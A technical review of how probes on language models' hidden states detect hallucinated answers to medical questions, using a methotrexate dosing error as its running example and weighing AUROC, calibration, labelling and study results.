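# Internal-state hallucination detection as a safeguard for clinical language models

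## What would the detector check, and where would it sit in a clinical system?

Clinicians and patients put medical questions to large language models, and some of the answers contain hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the material the model received. A hallucination detector scores an answer for likely error so that software can warn the reader or withhold the answer. Many detectors use only the text. Internal-state detectors use the numbers the model computes while producing the text, because those numbers carry some information about whether the answer will be right.

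Methotrexate, a drug for psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis, shows how little a wrong answer can differ from a right one. Patients with these diseases usually take a low dose once a week. Suppose a doctor who rarely prescribes the drug asks a model for the dose, and the model replies in a clear sentence that the patient should take 15 mg once a day. The amount is ordinary, and only the word "day" is wrong. People have made the same mistake. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg on five consecutive days and developed mouth sores and skin blisters. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers that found 173 methotrexate errors, nearly a third of which involved wrong daily use, and nine deaths.

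The methotrexate exchange is invented, but chatbots do make this type of error. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* describes a test in which ChatGPT stated that patients could take the HIV drug ainovirine with or without food, although the official instructions require an empty stomach. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that such statements have the same confident tone as correct ones. A busy reader therefore has little to help tell them apart.

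### From question to screen

The doctor's question enters the model as tokens, which pass through a series of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. The last hidden states determine which token is likely to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from answers they have already marked right or wrong. It turns the hidden states of a new answer into an error score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system raises a flag, which can be a warning on the screen or an automatic action in the background.

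A probe can run before the model starts writing, when the hidden state reflects only the question. A question it flags could go straight to a pharmacist. But a medical question reveals little about how the model will handle it. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of models for local devices, fitted a text classifier to the questions alone. Its AUROC, a measure explained below on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, was 0.74 on general reasoning problems and 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Whether a model gets a medical question right seems to depend on whether it has the particular fact, and the wording barely reveals this. Probes that read the model's processing of the question did better than the text classifier but were still weak on the medical tasks. Probes that read the hidden state after the answer did better again.

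A detector could also act while the model is writing. Many current models reason before they answer, and a probe could halt them during that reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes on models that run the same layers repeatedly, both early in the reasoning and at the line that gives the final answer. For comparisons across questions, the early probes added little to a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which is closer to the task in the methotrexate case.

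The remaining option is to run the probe after the model finishes its answer but before the doctor sees it, so the probe can use the whole answer. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a system can respond to a detection by declining to answer, telling the user that the answer is unreliable, or searching for better sources. The doctor might therefore see no dose, a dose with a warning beside it, or a dose that the system has then looked up in a drug reference.

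All of this has to happen on the computer that runs the model, because the hidden states are there. A hospital that sends its questions to a company's model usually gets back only text, so the company would have to run the probe or share the hidden states. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, judge the approach better suited to in-house teams with access to the system than to external validators. The need for this access also explains why most of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the open-weight models studied are far smaller than the models in leading products.

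### Three clinical uses

What a detector should check depends on the model's task. In the methotrexate question, the model answers from what it learned in training. There is no document to check the answer against, so the detector has to estimate whether it is true. Patients also use models this way. A West Health–Gallup survey from late 2025, reported by epocrates, found that one in four US adults had turned to AI tools for health advice.

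In the second use, software searches the medical literature or a set of guidelines and gives the model relevant passages to answer from. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, works this way. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the service avoided fabricated citations but misinterpreted sources even when it cited them accurately.

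The third use is summarising a patient's record. Invented details can be hard to notice here because the reader asked for a summary to avoid reading the record. Artsi and colleagues give examples from emergency-department discharge summaries by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long since superseded. The summaries included follow-up visits that nobody had arranged and a "headache" where the source text was blacked out. AI scribes, which draft the clinical note from a consultation, do a similar job. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found such errors, and that 27 scribe products were in use.

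When a model works from documents, its answer can be judged on whether it is correct, meaning true, or faithful, meaning supported by those documents. A detector trained on one standard may be of little use for the other. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters "methotrexate 15 mg daily" in a patient's record. A summary that repeats the line is faithful but incorrect. If the summary silently changes "daily" to "weekly", it is probably correct but unfaithful, and it hides a mistake that somebody should investigate.

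Clinicians already use these tools routinely. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024; 28% generate chart summaries and 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis. These are self-reports, but usage logs also show widespread use. In an October 2026 JAMA paper, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues counted 703,265 monthly users of OpenEvidence among US clinicians in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that clinicians often asked about fields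 other than their own, in 35% of questions in some specialties and up to 88% in emergency medicine. Wrong doses are presumably hardest for them to spot unaided in those fields. Three of the JAMA paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the paper has no data on whether the answers were right.

### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

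AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. If every score in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but a clinician who read the scores as probabilities would draw different conclusions. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated detector gives each of a set of answers a 20% chance of error, about 20% of them are wrong. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bands by predicted probability, find the gap in each band between the average prediction and the observed frequency, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a band with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. A perfect ECE is zero. Because ECE describes a batch of answers, it cannot show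 which of them are wrong.

The usefulness of a flag also depends on the base rate and the positive predictive value. The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong before any detector is applied, and it varies widely by model. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* reported factual inaccuracies in none of 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking and nine of 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If six of ten flagged answers are wrong, it is 60%. For a detector with the same AUROC, this value falls as errors become rarer, because there are more correct answers to flag by mistake.

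### Unsure errors and consistent errors

If the doctor asked the model the methotrexate question ten times, the answers might split between "once a week" and "once a day", or all ten might be "once a day". This matters because many detectors rely in some way on signs of uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues give a medical example of the split. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the KRAS G12C protein, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions were identical. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. They say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

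Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limitation affects detection. For each question, they took the model's single most likely answer and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as it, they classed it as a self-consistent error. They classed any other wrong answer as inconsistent. They then tested detectors on each class separately, using four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from trivia and school science. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which was worse than chance in most tests. The drop was smaller for probes trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

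Larger models may not solve the problem. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with scale, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for today's leading models, which the study did not cover, a growing share of their remaining errors will be self-consistent, the kind that is hardest to detect. A second model can help somewhat, because different models tend to repeat different errors. A 70-billion-parameter model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter model from another family consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised detection scores for self-consistent errors in every pairing the team tried.

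Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors differently. They vary the wording of the question and the instructions as well as the random sampling, and check whether any version produces the right answer. An error that is consistent by Tan's test can therefore still be corrected by rephrasing. For errors that no rephrasing corrected, Kim and colleagues found signals from inside the model more informative than signals from its output. Together with Tan's numbers, this suggests that probes add the most on persistent errors but are also least reliable there.

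The term "confabulation" can confuse anyone reading these papers together. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next, but Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist whatever the wording, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

Both sorts of error occur in medicine. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's findings on drug interactions varied when the researchers repeated the same query. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots from 2024 whether 100 elderly patients needed different doses because of their kidney function, and asked again eight days later. By contrast, overall quality scores in this study did not differ significantly between the two rounds. This does not prove that each error recurred, but it is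 a reason to doubt that asking twice catches many errors.

*Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with prompts written as if by caregivers of diabetic children with high blood sugar. Rapid-acting insulin keeps working for several hours, so another dose during that time can push blood sugar dangerously low. In 98% of 50 prompts, which varied the child's age, sex and glucose level, ChatGPT's chat interface advised an immediate dose without an adequate warning about insulin already given. The lowest rate, for Claude Opus 5.5, was 34%. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, because the danger comes from the missing warning. A probe trained only on true and false statements has not been trained to detect that omission.

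The obvious remedy for a confident mistake is to check it against outside evidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for errors that stem from wrong knowledge, and reports that no family of detectors performed best on every benchmark. A drug reference would catch "once a day" even if the model repeated it consistently. Outside evidence helps less when no reference covers the question or when the model has misread the reference it was given.

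### What the safeguard has to do

For patient care, a detector has to meet three requirements. It must find errors in the clinical task at hand, including errors the model makes consistently, and a good score on trivia is weak evidence that it can. Its scores must be interpretable, so that a hospital choosing a threshold can predict how many answers will be flagged and how many of those flags will be right. People other than the developer must also be able to check the detector, so they need access to the test data, the threshold, the model version and a record of past flags. A detector can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a probe might rank methotrexate answers almost perfectly but run on a company's server, where no hospital pharmacist can find out why it failed to flag "once a day".

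## How does a detector read a model's internal states?

To build a probe, a developer asks the model many questions, grades its answers and trains a classifier to predict the grades from the stored hidden states. The basic design does not change the language model.

### Building a probe

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with medical questions. They drew 650 questions from each of nine collections, including drug enquiries, patient forums and licensing examinations. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered them all, and a second model graded each answer against the collection's reference answer. For each question, the team stored one hidden state, a vector of 2,560 numbers, from a layer about halfway through the model at the last token before the answer. They held back some questions to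 test the finished probe.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which has the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into one between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the estimated chance that the answer is wrong.

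Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and training had produced the weights w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.5) and the constant b = −0.2. Then w·h = 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.2. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance of an error.

Training means finding the w and b that give the smallest total penalty over the marked answers. The penalty is −ln(p) for an answer that was wrong and −ln(1 − p) for one that was right. In the example it would be 0.31 if the answer was wrong and 1.31 if it was right, so the penalty is largest when the probe is confident and mistaken. Developers usually add a further penalty for large weights, because a hidden state often has more numbers than there are training answers, and the probe could otherwise fit the training set perfectly by relying on chance patterns in it.

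A simpler method, the difference of means, avoids this search. The developer averages the hidden states of the wrong answers and those of the right answers, then measures how far a new hidden state lies from the midpoint of the two averages, along the line between them. If the wrong answers average (1, 0, 2) and the right ones (0, −2, 0), the difference is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the midpoint is (0.5, −1, 1). The hidden state from the example differs from the midpoint by (0, 0, 1). The dot product of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 2) is 2, and dividing by the length gives a score of 0.67. The score is positive, so the answer falls on the wrong-answer side, but 0.67 is a distance, not a 67% chance of error.

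The last step is to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 flags the first example, but 0.8 does not. *HARISSA* sets its thresholds by adding up penalties: 1 for a wrong answer that reaches the user, a smaller amount μ for passing the question to a person, and a further amount for each second of delay. Leaving delay aside, delivering an answer with error probability p carries an average penalty of p, and deferring carries a penalty of μ, so the system should defer whenever p is greater than μ. A clinic that considered one wrong dose as bad as twenty needless calls to the pharmacist would set μ at 0.05 and refer every answer with more than a 5% chance of error to the pharmacist. This rule requires p to be a real probability, which raw probe scores often are not.

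### The 2023 design and its test sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, developed much of the current method. They argued that a model needs some representation of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a likely continuation is that people used to believe this. The model may still write a false sentence because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. It is hard to find a true ending for "Pluto is the smallest", for instance, and GPT-4 gave a false one.

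One test of this idea used 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. The sentences were fed to two models of about 7 billion parameters each, and a small neural network was trained to tell true from false using the models' hidden states. Each time, the network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving a model a few solved examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true achieved at most 56% accuracy.

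Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, but they objected to the test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had made most of the false ones by swapping in a random entry from a table, which produced statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Language models seldom write anything so absurd. On 245 sentences that one of the models had written itself, the same kind of probe was only about 64% accurate. Servedio and colleagues then built harder test sets from false statements that were plausible to the model and from its own answers to questions. They concluded that the earlier findings held in part but that probes still had trouble with text the model had written. The methotrexate answer, which has one plausible but wrong word, is similar to this harder material.

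### Choosing the layer and the token

Azaria and Mitchell found the clearest signal in the middle layers, and later work mostly agrees that the best layer lies between the middle and the end. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose confidence information that this choice does not need. The best layer varies between models, so a hospital that switched to a new model would have to search for it again. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*, and the best layer ranged from the 10th to the 17th. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that the best layer in the Qwen3 family was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end.

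Searching for the best layer can make a probe look better than it is. If researchers try thirty layers and report the one with the highest test score, part of that score is luck. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) avoided this by choosing the layer on 10,000 questions that they used for nothing else. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fixed the layer in advance when they applied the probe to other datasets, but chose it on the test questions when they compared styles of writing. This probably had little effect on the style comparison, since they report that around eight layers typically did about as well as the best one.

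The choice of token determines whether the probe can use only the question or the answer as well. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two on three small models and four sets of general and professional questions, and including the answer gave a higher AUROC in all twelve combinations. For Qwen-2.5-7B on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.94. The difference could be decisive in the methotrexate case, because a probe that runs before the answer gives the same score whether the model then writes "week" or "day".

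Who wrote the answer also matters. Mishra and colleagues put a medical question and a proposed answer into the prompt, asked the model whether the answer was correct, and recorded the hidden state before it replied. Half of the answers were right, and half were wrong options from an examination. This gives balanced data, but it resembles a check on somebody else's text. A safeguard has to judge answers that the model was inclined to give, and Servedio's results suggest that this is harder.

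### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell's neural network had about 1.1 million parameters for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, whereas logistic regression would have needed 4,097 parameters. The simpler probe often performs nearly as well. Mishra and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network on medical statements and found no meaningful gain from the network, while the difference of means did about as well as either. Bhatnagar and colleagues used larger networks, with 3 to 37 million parameters, and some of these networks take in the hidden states of all the question's tokens at once.

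A linear probe also needs few examples. In the trivia experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a difference of means computed from 160 questions worked reasonably well, and 2,560 questions matched the result from the full set of 48,540. A hospital could label a few thousand answers, but it is less clear whether that would be enough for clinical questions, since an average over trivia may settle with fewer examples than one over every drug and disease.

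Because the signal is spread thinly across the hidden state, a probe can also do well using only a fraction of the state's numbers. Jafar and colleagues kept 250 of the 2,560 numbers, chosen at random, and their probes did better on medical datasets they had not been trained on than probes that used all 2,560. Vankadaru and colleagues recorded the outputs of neurons inside a layer and found that 500 random neurons matched or beat the whole layer in every model. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find a few "hallucination neurons" to inspect or switch off. Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to correct errors by pushing the model's activations along the directions that best separated right from wrong answers. This did not reliably reduce hallucination, so a probe of this sort can support a warning, but correcting the error requires another method.

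### Who decides what counts as wrong

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, including any that are wrong. Exam answer keys are the easiest source of labels and leave little room for dispute, but they limit the training data to questions with one listed answer. A doctor's question about a particular patient seldom comes with a list of possible answers.

Developers need a judge to grade free-text answers because simple string matching marks a correct answer wrong if it uses different words. It can also mark a wrong answer right because the correct one appears somewhere in the reasoning. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference, while Jafar and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. If the judge misses a subtle dosing error, the probe learns to accept that error, and the test counts this as a success.

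Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of their own labels in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date, citation or similar item in an answer and mark whether it found support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the marks on a sample of 50 items. The team also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unaltered items as errors. It also labelled an item as hallucinated when the search found too little evidence either way, so it could mislabel obscure but true facts.

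None of the probes described here was trained on physicians' judgments of a model's output, though physicians would be the natural judges of clinical answers. Mishra and colleagues came closest with a small test that used 84 questions members of the public had posted online. Verified clinicians had replied to these questions, and the team took the correct claim from each reply. Having physicians mark thousands of answers by hand would be expensive, but it would allow finer labels than yes or no. Yes-or-no labels count a misspelt brand name and a sevenfold overdose as the same kind of error, so they don't train a probe to score the overdose higher.

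### Predicting the error before the answer

Several recent detectors read the model's internal states from the question alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on trivia and tested it on other subjects, using six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.83 for trivia, 0.88 for placing cities in countries and 0.71 for the birth years of notable people. It was 0.50, no better than guessing, for multi-step school mathematics problems. The detector gave its lowest scores to questions the models answered with "I don't know", which suggests it measures something like confidence.

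The probe's worst misses fit that reading. It predicted that one of the models would get A. A. Milne's birth year right, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The model evidently had information about Milne but got one digit wrong. Dosing errors may often look like this, with one wrong number or word about a familiar drug.

A question-only score can also depend mostly on the question's wording rather than the model's internal state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) checks for one such shortcut, prompt length. Its probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so it explains part of the result but far from all of it. The signal is weaker in medicine. On Jafar and colleagues' nine collections, probes tested on the same collection they were trained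 on averaged an AUROC of only 0.62.

Developers may be able to reuse a probe across models. *FacLens* (2025) reports that hidden states of factual questions show similar patterns in different models, and that adapting a probe that reads only the question to another model takes less work than building a new one.

### Following a long answer

A single score suits a one-line answer, but a clinical reply may run to several paragraphs with one wrong detail, and a doctor who sees a warning over the whole text still has to find it. Mrykhin and Malykh describe work by Han and colleagues (2025), who addressed this by training linear probes on individual claims. Obeso and colleagues score each token instead. They apply the logistic formula at a layer 95% of the way through the model as it generates text, and give each name, date or citation the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for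 example, only the final digits may be wrong, and a high score on those digits gives the whole date a high score.

The researchers trained probes on long answers to factual prompts about many subjects and tested models of up to 70 billion parameters. With Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on new prompts of the same kind. It did equally well on HealthBench, a set of health conversations not used in its training. Semantic entropy, which the researchers had to adapt for long text, scored 0.71 on the new prompts and 0.60 on HealthBench. For the 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they had.

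The team also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters inside the language model that are trained along with the probe. This raised the AUROC on the 70-billion-parameter model to about 0.90. At a threshold where the detector flagged 10% of the supported items, it found roughly 70% of the hallucinated ones. In another test, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score passed the threshold. Any worthwhile drop in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues judge this insufficient for high-stakes use. Noisy labels may explain some of the shortfall, but the results are not enough to tell.

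Detectors may miss dosing errors because the labels cover items that are false in themselves, such as an invented study or a wrong date. If an answer wrongly recommends 15 mg of methotrexate daily, the drug, the amount and daily dosing all exist, and the error lies in how the answer combines them. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such relational errors may contain no single item to mark. Their probes did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, which have no such items either, so the signal may be broader than the labels. Whether it extends to doses needs to be tested directly.

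### Changes between layers and learned inputs

Other designs have the same goal but give the classifier different inputs. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. In each layer, the attention part adds information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part adds information drawn mainly from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The method compares the direction of the change with the tokens that attention focused on. A close match means that the layer mostly moved information around within the text, while a poor match means that stored knowledge dominated. The method then averages over the tokens to get one number per layer, and a small neural network turns these few dozen numbers into a score.

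The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four general datasets, none of them medical. It beat Azaria and Mitchell's design in ten of twelve comparisons. It has fewer than 16,000 parameters, which is small compared with theirs but more than plain logistic regression needs. The idea is appealing for answers based on patient records, where a detector should flag when the model draws on memory instead of the record. Attention-based detectors develop it further.

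Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few extra vectors among the input tokens, usually at the beginning, and train them together with a linear probe so that the model's hidden states become easier to classify. With five vectors and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this means training 24,577 numbers. The method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, failing only with the smallest model on medical examination questions. On trivia with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.87. The gain depends on the test data being similar to the training data. When the researchers trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third, using a different model, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.63.

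### What it costs

Running a basic probe takes very little computation. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers requires 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process each token. In *HARISSA*, the probes added no measurable delay. They could also save time by identifying which questions needed slow reasoning. When a 4-billion-parameter model used slow reasoning on every medical examination question, it answered 86.2% correctly and took 81 seconds per question. When the probes were used to select which questions needed it, the model answered 85.7% correctly and took 33 seconds per question.

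The heavy computation happens during preparation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly to collect hidden states, and then trained each probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Labelling by web search takes still more resources. Newer designs are also less efficient. Mrykhin and Malykh needed about 85 minutes of processor time to train their vectors for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 27 hours in their most demanding case. Because inserted vectors alter the hidden states, a system must process the text a second time to leave the original answer unchanged.

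Adapters raise a different problem because they change the model that writes the answers. Obeso and colleagues limited the change by penalising it during training. Their adapted 8-billion-parameter model kept its general knowledge scores, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89. *HARISSA* also relies on fine-tuning the model. A hospital that had already tested a model for clinical use would need to test the altered version as well, or keep the original for writing answers and run the altered copy alongside it as a detector.

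### Who can run one

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its hidden states, either during an answer or afterwards by feeding the same text through again. A company can therefore do this for its own models, but its customers cannot reconstruct the hidden states from the text and token probabilities they may receive. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested a similar question-only probe on proprietary models in 2022, without releasing the code.

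As far as public information shows, no major closed-model provider, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offers hidden states or probe scores to clinical customers. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up only about 8 kilobytes, and a probe score is a single number, so size is unlikely to be the reason. Without that access, a hospital that wants a probe today has to run an open-weight model itself or buy from a vendor that does. Running the model on site helps privacy because patient data can stay on the premises, but the models that fit on local hardware are weaker. *HARISSA* also cites evidence that rural and independent hospitals, which often lack the staff and funds for such a system, already adopt AI at lower rates.

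If a hospital can't read a closed model's hidden states, it could partly work around this by feeding the model's text through an open-weight model and running a probe on that second model's hidden states. The probe measures how the second model processes the claim and has no access to the first model's internal states. Obeso and colleagues tried this among five open-weight models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the size of the detecting model mattered more than whether it had written the answer. However, all of Obeso's probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text includes facts that a smaller model hasn't learned. A hospital would face this problem if it checked a leading closed model with a smaller model run on its own servers. Neither team tested text from a closed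 model.

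## How well do probes find wrong answers to medical questions?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether probes can find wrong answers, both mainly with medical exam questions. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would get wrong. Mishra and colleagues showed models right and wrong answers and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes clearly beat guessing, with main AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86. But part of that performance comes from features of the test questions, and the models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters.

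### Predicting a model's own errors

Vankadaru and colleagues gave each of four open-weight models about 21,000 questions. BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA have 7 billion parameters and extra training on medical text, while Llama-3.1-8B is a general model. The questions came from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing examination; MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance examinations; and two parts of PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. Experts labelled one part of PubMedQA, and software generated the other. The team counted every wrong answer as a hallucination and trained a logistic-regression probe on activations from the moment the model began to answer.

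AUROC ranged from 0.77 for PMC-LLaMA to 0.86 for Llama. Probes that used only the prompt scored 0.77 to 0.84, so most of the signal is present before the model writes anything.

These figures pool the four sets, although the models' error rates differed greatly between them. Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the automatic PubMedQA questions. A probe could rank most wrong answers above most right ones without any information about individual answers, just by giving every MedQA question a high score and every automatic PubMedQA question a low one.

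The "set only" column in the table below shows how well this shortcut would work alone. It gives the AUROC, calculated from the team's error counts, of a hypothetical detector that knows only which set a question comes from. The other columns give the team's own results, first for all the questions together and then for probes trained and tested within one set.

| Model | All sets | Set only | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA (expert) | PubMedQA (automatic) |
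|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the pooled score is barely higher than the shortcut's. The team's confidence intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but they don't account for this problem because they measure how much the score would vary across samples with the same mix of questions.

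The low probe scores for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA on MedQA may also reflect guessing by the models. Both got about three quarters of the questions wrong, as expected from blind guessing among four options, and a probe cannot predict whether a blind guess will be right. Llama is more informative because it got only 29% of MedQA wrong. Its probe scores of 0.79 on MedQA and 0.86 on MedMCQA are probably this study's best estimates of how well a probe predicts a reasonably competent model's own examination errors. Its score of 0.97 on automatic PubMedQA questions is based on only 89 wrong answers out of 4,992.

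### Telling planted errors from right answers

Mishra and colleagues built their test from 500 MedQA questions, pairing each with its correct answer and with a randomly chosen wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles (textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual internet language), producing 4,000 items. The researchers trained the main probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100, so the facts in the test were not in the probe's training data.

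On textbook items, AUROC ranged from 0.73 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.80 for Llama-3-8B, with a mean of 0.775 over four models. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probes classified 64% to 74% of the items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 test questions. The 95% interval for Llama's AUROC runs from 0.74 to 0.86. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.49, so the real probes had learned something related to correctness.

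The probes may have partly learned to detect answer length, because Claude tended to make correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones when it rewrote them. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten items. The team therefore trained and tested new probes on the original MedQA options, where word count alone had an AUROC of just 0.52. The new probes' mean AUROC fell to 0.653. Length does not explain the whole signal, but 0.65 is a more cautious estimate than 0.775 for answers whose wording does not hint at whether they are correct.

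The team also read the probe's most confident mistakes on Llama. One item described a 62-year-old with worsening pain in the finger joints, and the wrong answer was that the immune system was attacking the cartilage. That would be plausible for rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. The probe scored the wrong answer 1.000 for correctness. Five of the eight most confident mistakes were of this kind in both the patient style and the casual style.

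The probe also repeatedly misjudged negated sentences. It gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer stating that the drug bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Seven of the 32 mistakes in the team's tally were of this type. The tally covers one model and only its most confident mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often negation causes probe errors in general. These errors matter in medicine because many safety instructions are negative. A probe might wrongly flag a correct warning not to take methotrexate every day.

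### Changing the style, the specialty or the question collection

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a probe trained on one kind of text works on another. Many of their tests changed several things at once, such as the topic, the wording and how the wrong answers were written, while Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

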